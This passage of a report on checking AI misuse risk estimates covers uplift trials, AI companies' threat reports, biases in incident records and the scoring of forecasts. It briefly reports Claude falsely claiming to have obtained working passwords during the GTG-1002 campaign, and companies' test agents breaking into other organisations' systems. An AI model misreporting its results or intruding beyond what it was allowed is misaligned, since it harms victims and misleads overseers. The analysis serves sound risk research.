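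That answer is hard to reconcile with the first survey, in which the median forecast was that 27% of the LLM group would succeed, yet the median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the forecasters had expected a higher success rate without LLMs, and the medians may come from different people. Still, many forecasters seem not to have based their outbreak forecasts on their view of what beginners can do. The trial was a fair test of their laboratory forecasts but only a very indirect test of their outbreak forecasts.

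### The next trial

After seeing the result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the LLM group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ranged only from 6% to 7.5%. The forecasters agreed more closely than the evidence justifies, since four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate from 2% to 13% for the 2025 models alone. The 7% may also be too low if bad advice was the main barrier.

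Repeating the trial with the same number of people could reveal a large error in that forecast. If the true success rate were 7%, there would be less than a 2% chance of 11 or more successes among 77 people. But a trial of that size could hardly distinguish the forecast for 2026 from the one for 2030, which correspond to about five and eight successes.

No repeat with newer models appears to have been published, although Active Site says it is committed to running more trials. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI capabilities, one of the trial's co-authors proposes running one about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. He considers the predictions collected beforehand, which were cheap compared with the trial, a very useful reference point.

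## Comparing estimates with real malware campaigns

Records of real campaigns (series of attacks that investigators attribute to one person or group) involve actual criminals and victims, unlike RAND's trial. But analysts can't control the conditions of these attacks, so they have no comparison group of criminals assigned to work without AI. Most failed attempts also leave no public trace, and investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI.

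The gaps differ for each term of a risk model.

| Term | Who holds records | What they can show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | AI companies, police, researchers who monitor criminal forums | Accounts that misused a model | Attackers who run their own copy of a model or use no AI |
| Attempts per attacker | AI companies, security companies | Targets in the campaigns they caught | Attempts that nobody noticed or recorded |
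| Probability of success | Victims, incident investigators | Confirmed break-ins | Most failures |
| Damage per success | Victims, police, survey organisations | Ransoms, thefts and repair costs | Unreported losses, the value of stolen secrets |

An AI company can watch an attacker prepare but may never learn what happened to the victim, who seldom knows which software the attacker used, despite knowing what damage the attack did.

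### What 832 banned accounts can show

Anthropic has published an unusually large set of records on the first term. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studies 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorts 13,873 observed actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. About two thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malware, the step that the malware pilot's experts estimated. Only 54 used it to move between computers inside a victim's network.

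These counts show where attackers use AI, not where it makes them more successful. They also can't show how many attackers there are, because the researchers chose the 832 accounts from those Anthropic had banned, selecting ones with records detailed enough to classify.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers conduct more sophisticated operations, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

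Better detection could in principle explain the whole increase. The share would rise from 33% to about 55% if the mix of attackers stayed the same all year but Anthropic became about two and a half times better at catching and documenting the riskier accounts relative to the others. Guru and colleagues also found more requests for help with work inside networks that the attackers had already entered, and fewer for help with developing tools. That makes a real shift in behaviour more plausible, though the evidence comes from the same selected accounts.

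Even a real shift would not test the pilot's estimate. The score adds up the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact, so someone who writes working malware and never deploys it can still score highly. This is sensible for deciding whom to watch, but a risk model multiplies its terms, so malware that nobody deploys counts as no damage. Guru and colleagues say that their scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

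### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

One account holder in the study, a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, received the maximum score of 100. This group ran the Chinese state-sponsored campaign mentioned earlier, which Anthropic describes in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025, Anthropic detected the group using Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and later confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work.

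The case comes closer than most to giving a success rate, because Anthropic could see attempts that failed. If "a handful" means five, the rate is 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 34%. But Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them, which may have stopped some attempts before they could succeed. Anthropic could also see only what the group did with Claude. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so a count of successes based on Claude's output would have been too high.

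There is also no record of how the same group performs without AI. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Toby Murray (2025), a University of Melbourne researcher and not the Murray of the malware pilot, calls the success rate low and suggests that Claude's false claims may explain it. But a group attacking 30 major organisations without AI might have broken into fewer.

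The 80–90% figure is the share of the work Claude did, not how much more the group achieved. If people supplied only 10–20% of the effort and staff time were the only constraint, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations, a large uplift in attempts per attacker. However, the staff also had to check Claude's results, and Anthropic doesn't report how many operations the group ran before it had AI.

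Other experts doubted the figure itself. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card, who called the announcement "a marketing stunt". The Stack quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. The most useful criticism, from Murray and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that let other organisations check whether the same group attacked them. Without them, outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for both the attack and Claude's part in it. The lack of indicators is a good reason to give the case less weight, though it isn't evidence that the attack didn't happen.

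### More recent threat reports

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is easier to check. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a Russian-linked espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. Anthropic lists indicators of compromise for this campaign and notes that in July 2026 Microsoft had described the same method of stealing data and delivering malware. A second company's account makes it much more likely that the campaign happened as described, but Anthropic doesn't cite Microsoft as confirming what AI contributed.

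In another case, criminals collected over 2,100 sets of access tokens (digital keys to online accounts) from more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also highlights two Chinese undergraduates whose automated system produced more than a dozen possible new software vulnerabilities in one month.

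Anthropic warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable and novel ones. They can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Anthropic also says it tries to measure uplift, but nobody observed these attackers working without AI, so an investigator has to judge what they could have done on their own. An analyst who used that judgement to check an expert's estimate would be comparing one expert opinion with another.

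Google's reports draw on a wider range of evidence. The November 2025 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described attackers using new AI-enabled malware in active operations. The February 2026 edition reported that AI was making attackers more productive at reconnaissance, deception and malware development. For the May 2026 edition, Google combined records from its Gemini models, its own research, and investigations by Mandiant, its incident response company. An organisation with both model records and incident investigations could in principle connect an attacker's use of a model to what happened to the victim.

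The May report included Google's first case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit (code that uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that Google believes AI helped develop. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the attacker planned to use it widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented this. A fair record would count the case as an attempt that defenders may have stopped, because a database of only damaging attacks would omit it and understate how useful AI was to attackers.

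National agencies have published less that is relevant to these estimates. Three American agencies issued a joint advisory about AI in September 2026, but CyberScoop reports that it accused Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models, which is a different problem from criminals using AI in attacks.

### How missing failures distort a success rate

Successful attacks are easier to notice than failed ones, because victims usually know when their files have been encrypted. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts, and someone notices 60% of the successes but only 5% of the failures. Here is how this would affect the pilot's 25% baseline and the upper end of its 30–35% estimate for early 2025 models.

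| | True rate 25% | True rate 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 250 | 350 |
| Successes that someone notices | 150 | 210 |
| Failures | 750 | 650 |
| Failures that someone notices | 37.5 | 32.5 |
| Apparent success rate | 80% | 87% |

An analyst who compared the 80% with an expert's 25% would conclude the expert had badly underestimated criminals, even though the expert's estimate was exactly right. The bias also hides most of the uplift, because AI has multiplied the true rate by 1.4 but the apparent rate by only 1.08.

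The analyst could correct for this if they knew the detection rates. A success is 12 times as likely to be noticed as a failure (60% divided by 5%), so the apparent ratio of successes to failures is 12 times too high. Dividing the apparent ratio of 4 to 1 by 12 gives 1 to 3, which is a true success rate of 25%. In practice, the analyst would have to guess the factor of 12. If it were 6, an apparent success rate of 80% would correspond to a true rate of 40%, and if it were 24, to 14%.

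Comparing only the successes that people notice, and ignoring the failures, may work better. In the example, these rise from 150 to 210, the correct factor of 1.4. The comparison works only if the number of attempts and the share of successes that people notice both stay the same, and AI could easily change that share. The Russian-linked group in Anthropic's report had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. If such methods reduced the share of noticed successes from 60% to 40%, the count would fall from 150 to 140 even though the attackers were succeeding more often.

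### An academic prototype in the incident records

A record can also be wrong about whether an attack took place. In August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced PromptLock as the first known ransomware to use a language model while running. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files for scanning. A week later, ESET added that academic researchers had contacted it because their prototype closely resembled PromptLock. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* confirms that NYU researchers made it. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, they had uploaded it without clearly marking where it came from.

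iTnews also writes that ESET took the files for the work of malicious actors. ESET's first announcement was more careful than that. It already called PromptLock a proof of concept, and ESET's longer post said that nobody had spotted it in actual attacks.

The prototype still entered a database of AI incidents and hazards. The entry, OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), accurately notes that it caused no actual harm. A risk model should count it as zero criminal attempts. Counting database entries without reading them would add an attack that never happened, and counting malware samples would add several, because ESET lists several files from this one project.

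### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025), a working paper from MIT Sloan and the company Safe Security, contained a much larger miscount. It attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024, or about 81%, to "AI-enabled" groups.

The attacks by the eight groups in the paper's table add up to exactly 2,272. The researchers therefore counted every attack by a group with this label, whether or not the group used AI in that attack.

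The evidence for the label was also weak. For four of the eight groups, the paper cites advisories from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, but Gooding (2025) points out that none of these advisories mention AI. Without those four groups' 1,707 attacks, the share falls to 20%. For a fifth group, Akira, the source is a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a prediction about the year after the data end. Without Akira's 314 attacks as well, the share falls to 9%, and even those remaining attacks are counted only because of a label given to each group as a whole. The paper also describes the worms WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, although both date from 2017 and spread using exploits leaked from the NSA, an American intelligence agency.

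The claim grew stronger as people repeated it. The paper's statistics refer to attacks by groups that use AI, but its summary says that AI "drives" 80% of attacks. By September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) described the attacks as "powered by artificial intelligence". TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after security researchers ridiculed it, and Techzine adds that MIT announced a revised version.

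Beaumont, one of the critics, went further. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying that incident investigators still find attackers getting in by classic methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, and that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". Those findings are good evidence about how attackers get in, but weaker evidence that AI plays no part, because a criminal who writes malware with a chatbot may still get in with a stolen password.

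### Malware that showed no sign of AI

The VoidLink malware is an example of AI use that investigators would normally miss. When the security company Check Point found it in December 2025, its quality suggested a well-funded team. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) explains that the developer had left a folder of internal files publicly accessible online. The files included instructions to an AI coding assistant and showed that AI had written almost all of the code, probably under one person's direction. Check Point's researchers then gave the same specifications to the same kind of tool and got similar code. They ask how many other sophisticated malware projects used AI without leaving such evidence.

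The VoidLink case is good evidence that AI can write advanced malware quickly, but it can't support a speedup of 30 times. The files contain a plan for three teams working for 30 weeks, and the malware was running within about a week. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes this as work that would normally have taken the full 30 weeks. However, AI wrote the plan, and the three teams never existed. Nobody measured how long people would take to build VoidLink without AI, and this developer was evidently skilled.

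The digest adds that most of the visible evidence comes from criminal forums, where the less sophisticated users are. More capable developers leave far fewer traces. The digest recommends assuming by default that attackers used AI to help develop malware. Defenders lose little from this assumption, but an analyst who made it would have no cases for the "without AI" group.

### Break-ins by the companies' own test agents

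In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems. These intrusions had real victims, but they shouldn't be used to check misuse estimates, which concern people who use AI to do deliberate harm. No criminal chose the targets, and the number of attempts depended on the companies' testing schedules. Including these cases in a count of AI-enabled attacks would overstate criminal activity.

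The break-ins belong mainly in a separate model of accidents during AI development. They could still provide some evidence about what an agent can do against a real company's defences, which RAND's trial could not because its targets were passive.

### Building a comparison series

Analysts can learn about AI's effect from a count of recent attacks only if they can compare it with the number they would have expected without AI. They usually start with attack counts from before late 2022, when capable chatbots became widely available. Several years of data are better than one, because attack numbers also change with police operations, ransom prices and wars.

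Two corrections are then necessary. Reports arrive late, so the most recent figures are always too low. Anthropic's report of September 2026, for example, includes activity that it had disrupted up to nine months earlier. Defenders also improve, so without AI the number of successes might have fallen. With invented figures, the calculation could look like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks per quarter before AI, with all reports in | 100 |
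| Successful attacks reported so far for the latest quarter | 56 |
| Divide by 0.5, the share of reports that normally arrive by this point | 112 |
| Divide by 0.8, because better defences would have prevented 20% of successes | 140 |
| Compare with the original 100 | 1.4 times as many |

Attacks appear to have fallen by almost half in the raw figures, but to have risen by 40% after the corrections. That estimate depends heavily on the corrections. If 60% of the reports had arrived instead of 50%, the increase would be about 17%.

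Analysts can estimate the reporting delay from how much the counts for earlier quarters rose as late reports arrived. The effect of better defences is harder to isolate. Analysts could run the same old attack tools against typical company defences every year, since any decline in the tools' success must come from the defenders. Defenders use AI too, so analysts have to decide whether to compare against a world where nobody has AI or one where only the attackers lack it. SaferAI's baseline concerns the attacker, so defenders should keep their AI in that comparison.

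A corrected ratio of 1.4 would still not confirm the pilot's estimate. It could mean that the same groups now succeed 35% of the time instead of 25%, or that 40% more groups are attacking and still succeeding 25% of the time. Records from AI companies could help distinguish these explanations if the companies used a consistent method to count the attackers they found and published the numbers.

### Cybercrime damage is too uncertain to show AI's effect

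A risk model is meant to predict total damage, but estimates of the actual total vary widely. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) reviewed 27 estimates of global cybercrime damage, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* estimates the total at about $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The $500 billion consists of $200 billion in direct losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses, and $100 billion in additional spending on defence.

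An increase of 20% would add $100 billion a year, which is enough to reach the damage thresholds in some AI companies' safety policies but only a ninth of the width of that interval. GovAI concludes that the data are too incomplete to detect such an increase directly, partly because many victims never report their losses.

Repeating the same survey every year would help, since an error that stays constant cancels out when analysts compare two years. The sample would still have to be large. If 80 businesses reported a serious attack one year and 96 the next, chance alone could easily explain the 20% increase.

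GovAI's definition of damage excludes stolen intellectual property and harm to national security, so a campaign like GTG-1002 would hardly affect the total. It includes spending on defence, which could rise because companies fear AI-enabled attacks, even if the attacks never increase. GovAI therefore suggests developing more specific indicators, such as AI-generated code in malware samples and changes in the number of people fraud operations hire.

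### Worm estimates that still await a test

GovAI has also published elicited estimates for one rare and very damaging kind of attack. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied worms (malware that spreads by itself) that encrypt or destroy data. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They think the main obstacle to building such a worm is obtaining an "elite exploit", which gives the attacker extensive control over widely used software without any action by its users.

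A survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters ran from July 2025 to January 2026, with 17–21 people answering in each round. Respondents estimated the damage in 2026 under two scenarios. In the baseline, AI stopped improving. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits within three months, and such models were freely available without safeguards. The median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage was roughly three times as high in the second scenario as in the baseline, and expected damage was two to five times as high.

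Neither scenario describes the real 2026. AI improved considerably, so the baseline doesn't apply. Halstead and Righetti don't think the other condition has been met, because nobody has publicly released a model like Claude Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. The presence or absence of a major worm in 2026 would therefore neither confirm nor contradict either estimate.

Waiting for worms would be a slow way to test the estimates even if the conditions held. If the annual probability of a worm were 3% in one scenario and 9% in the other, it would take about 36 years without a worm before that record was ten times as probable under the lower figure. Damage per worm is just as hard to estimate from so few cases. WannaCry stopped spreading after seven hours because of an accidental kill switch, and Halstead and Righetti think a worst-case version could have caused damage on the order of $100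 billion.

The condition is much easier to test. Researchers could give 20 moderately skilled hackers access to a model for three months in a secure setting. Four or more would succeed about 77% of the time if the true success rate were 25%, but less than 2% of the time if it were 5%. The trial would take five person-years, and the organisers would need a safe way to handle any exploits it produced. Scoring the respondents' forecasts of when AI would reach this level would also help. The median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster said 2029, and Halstead and Righetti already consider both dates conservative.

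Some historical evidence supports the claim about elite exploits. The NSA's exploits leaked in April 2017, and attackers used them in both WannaCry and NotPetya within three months. This suggests that some groups were ready to release a worm and lacked only the exploit. Both attacks depended on the same leak, though, so they count as a single case.

### Linking AI misuse to attacks

For most other attacks, nothing links the AI companies' records to the victims' records. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and threat intelligence teams build a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity. An entry could connect a banned account to an intrusion that investigators found separately, much as Anthropic connected its Russian-linked case to Microsoft's report.

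Matching the campaigns found by AI companies with those found by incident investigators could also help estimate how many campaigns both have missed. Ecologists count animals in a similar way, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If AI companies found 50 campaigns, incident investigators found 40 AI-assisted ones and ten were on both lists, the estimated total would be 50 × 40 / 10 = 200. This assumes that being on one list doesn't make a campaign more likely to be on the other. Campaigns by careless attackers probably end up on both, in which case the true total would be higher.

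The database would need more than confirmed AI cases to test an estimate of uplift. Companies would have to include failed attempts, with the model and the dates, and investigators would have to record attacks in which they looked for signs of AI and found none. Some of those attacks would be cases like VoidLink, so the database should also record how thoroughly the investigators looked.

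## Scoring forecasts over months and years

A risk modeller needs a longitudinal record to judge whether a particular panel is usually right. This is a dated series of forecasts by the same people or method, scored as the outcomes arrive. Trials and incident records are not enough, because a trial tests an estimate about particular AI systems on one set of tasks, and incident records cover only what investigators happened to find.

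### Keeping the record

Scoring forecasts over months and years is mostly record-keeping. The organisers store each forecast with its wording and date. If a forecaster revises a forecast, the organisers add the new figure and keep the old one.

Suppose a question about a cyberattack is open for 180 days and resolves "yes". A forecaster says 10% for the first 120 days, 40% for the next 50 and 95% for the last ten, when the attack is already in the news. The forecaster looks excellent if only the final figure is scored, but anyone who relied on the forecasts for the first four months would have been badly prepared. Organisers can instead score the figure from a date they chose in advance, or average the scores over all 180 days.

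Organisers also have to score the questions about attacks that never happened. If a panel gives 100 possible attacks a 5% chance each and five happen, its estimates were well calibrated. An analyst who looks back a year later may remember only the five attacks and perhaps 15 near misses, and conclude that the panel's 5% events happen a quarter of the time. Organisers should also keep cancelled questions in the record, with the reason for each, since they could otherwise drop the ones that embarrassed them.

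The record also needs a baseline forecast that requires no expertise, such as last year's rate or a continuation of the recent trend. If the experts' forecasts are no more accurate than the baseline, a risk modeller might as well use the baseline.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a grade. The two most common are:

Brier score = (p − o)²

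logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Analysts average the scores over all the questions, and lower is better for both. Someone who answers 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25.

In this invented example, four people forecast the same ten attacks, of which one happens.

| Forecaster | Forecast for the attack that happened | Forecast for the other nine | Brier | Logarithmic | Skill |
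|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0.33 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 5% | 0.051 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| C | 1% | 1% | 0.098 | 0.47 | −0.09 |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0.100 | Infinite | −0.11 |

Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If A thinks each attack has a 10% chance, A's expected Brier score is 0.09 for forecasting 10%, and 0.10 for forecasting either 0% or 20%.

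The rules differ in how they score a forecaster who dismissed an event that then happened. C and D have almost the same Brier score as A, but the logarithmic score is much worse for C and unbounded for D. For rare disasters the logarithmic score seems the better choice, because a risk model that puts an attack at 0% will never give anyone a reason to prepare for it. But one surprise can dominate the logarithmic score for years of forecasts, so it makes sense to report both scores.

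### Calibration and skill

A is perfectly calibrated, since one in ten of the events given 10% happened. But A gave every attack the same probability, which is no help in deciding which one to prepare for. B's forecasts for the attack that happened and for the others were well apart, and a skill score gives credit for that:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference's Brier score)

A positive skill score means the forecaster beat the reference, and a perfect forecaster scores 1. The table uses a reference of 10%, the actual frequency, which nobody could have known beforehand. Last year's rate is a fairer reference. If two of ten similar attacks had happened last year, the reference forecast would be 20%, with a Brier score of 0.10. A's skill score would then rise to 0.10, and D, who ruled out every attack, would match the reference. A skill score therefore means little unless the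 analyst states the reference and chose it before the outcomes were known.

### How many questions it takes

Forecasts of rare events take a long time to score. Suppose a panel gives a type of attack a 5% chance and the true rate is 10%. In a risk model, this error would halve the estimate of expected damage. But the panel's expected Brier score would be 0.0925, compared with 0.0900 for a correct forecast (lower is better), and chance variation would easily obscure that difference.

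Counting events is more direct. The number of independent questions needed to catch the error is approximately:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the forecast of 5% and p₁ the true rate of 10%. The value 1.645 is for a one-sided 5% test, which looks only for too many events, and 0.84 is for 80% power, as in the calculation for trials. The answer is about 150 questions. The panel's forecast implies seven or eight events among them, and the true rate implies 15. An analyst could reject the forecast after 13 or more events, which would occur less than 4% of the time if the panel were right. (At a true rate of 10% it would occur about 75% of the time, slightly short of 80%, because the formula is an approximation.)

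A panel that answered ten such questions every quarter would need almost four years, assuming the questions are independent. But questions about AI often depend on the same trend. If one new model is unusually good at hacking, a dozen questions about benchmarks, exploits and attacks may all resolve "yes". The usual correction multiplies the number of questions needed by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of questions that share a trend and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the panel would need about 420 questions and more than ten years.

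### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced one of the most useful records so far, because the same people forecast both near-term events and the end of civilisation. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and specialists to answer 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

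Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public was far less accurate, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules predict both well. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

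Participants were most surprised by the outcomes in AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are benchmarks of competition mathematics, exam questions and reading comprehension, respectively.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
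| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these outcomes were independent, the four together would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' figures as under the superforecasters'. But they all depended on how quickly language models improved. If they count as a single observation, the factor is closer to three, which is modest evidence in the experts' favour.

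The experts were much more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but only tied with them overall, partly because they did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technological progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. A risk modeller choosing a panel for questions about AI should probably give the AI results more weight than the overall tie, though the AI results come from only four related questions.

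### Accuracy now and risk in 2100

The tournament's organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's views. A record of accuracy could in principle have resolved this disagreement.

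So far, the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-run risks have all been close to zero, and none has been statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants held no distinctive view of the risk by 2100. One possible reason is that short-run and long-run forecasting are unrelated skills. Another is that 38 questions measure a person's accuracy too roughly to reveal a real link. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

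A good record on easier questions doesn't make a panel's misuse estimates credible. Someone who is good at predicting next year's benchmark scores isn't necessarily good at predicting epidemics. Similarly, in the laboratory trial's forecasting survey, the participants who were most accurate about the trial gave much the same outbreak risk as the rest.

### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. The AI Digest, an online publication, recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. Respondents tended to be early in their careers and to expect very powerful AI soon, so they were not a typical expert panel. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks are below, along with how far off a forecast of no change would have been.

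| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Actual | Forecast missed by | No-change rule missed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 47 points |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points | 48.1 points |
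| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points | 16.7 points |

The forecasters beat the no-change rule on all five benchmarks, unlike the individuals in the tournament. This is surely partly because the forecasts here are medians of many people's answers. Scores on these benchmarks were also changing quickly, so assuming no change was a weak strategy.

The largest miss in percentage points was on Cybench, the benchmark that the malware pilot used as its scale. Epoch AI suggests two reasons. Some respondents argued that the exercises were hard, and they did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought that companies would avoid scrutiny by not publishing high scores on a hacking test, so they were forecasting what companies would report rather than what their models could do. A panel whose one-year Cybench forecast is 20 points too low will expect a conditional estimate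 like the pilot's to apply later than it does.

This survey also shows why organisers need to keep earlier versions of the reference scores and results, as well as the forecasts. The reference scores changed several weeks after the survey opened, when OpenAI announced o3, and some respondents had already reasoned from the older figures. The table uses the updated scores. The OSWorld result was later corrected from 66.3% to 72.6%, so a forecast of 66% that had looked almost exact would then have been clearly too low.

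Three questions closer to misuse were about whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigned to its models for cybersecurity, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for autonomy. The median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three resolved "yes". The average Brier score is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) / 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge skill. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI removed that category.

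OpenAI's risk level is the company's judgement of what its model might enable, so the forecasters were predicting another expert assessment. Nobody had measured an improvement in what non-experts could do. Epoch AI's conclusion that the forecasters underestimated how much AI could help non-experts create weapons is therefore stronger than this outcome supports.

### Earlier records, and a bias that changed direction

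People have scored forecasts about AI since at least 2018. Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran a tournament with the AI Index in 2018 and 2019, and *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) gives an average Brier score of 0.146 on the questions that had resolved. The paper calls this "notably better than an uninformed forecaster", which is true if an uninformed forecaster answers 50% to every question. The score is less impressive if most of the questions were about unlikely events, because answering 10% to every question scores 0.09 when one event in ten happens.

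The same disagreement about references came up later, when critics called Metaculus's record on yes-or-no AI questions "near chance". Metaculus replied that its forecasts robustly beat naive baselines and that the critics had used a small subset of the questions or a questionable standard.

A 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, cited in Open Philanthropy (2023), found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Open Philanthropy (2023) itself analysed 69 resolved questions from a later Metaculus tournament on AI progress. By contrast, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked their benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023, and the results on MATH were in "the far right tail of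 their predicted distributions". By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

Some forecasters learn from feedback. But an analyst in 2021 who corrected for the bias in the record up to then would have lowered forecasts that turned out to be too low even without the correction.

### Forecasts of harm are mostly unscored

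Nearly all of these scores are for forecasts of what AI systems can do, rather than of the harm they cause. Developers publish benchmark results with every new model, but large attacks are rare, and investigators may take months to identify them or never learn that AI was involved. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the same difficulty for extreme risks in general, where feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies are hard to find.

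Forecasters who underestimate AI capabilities do not necessarily underestimate harm. People who forecast the results of the biology laboratory trial expected far more beginners to succeed with AI than actually did.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) should eventually narrow the gap. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the fourth round, which asked how AI would affect AI research and the leading technology companies.

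In the panel's ninth round, from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. That question can stay open for almost 25 years and will give only one outcome to score. It covers accidents as well as misuse, so a "yes" might not involve misuse at all.

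A question about cybercrime can be scored much sooner. The experts forecast the losses reported to the FBI, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The last column shows losses if they keep growing at that rate, about 27% per year.

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Recent trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
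| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

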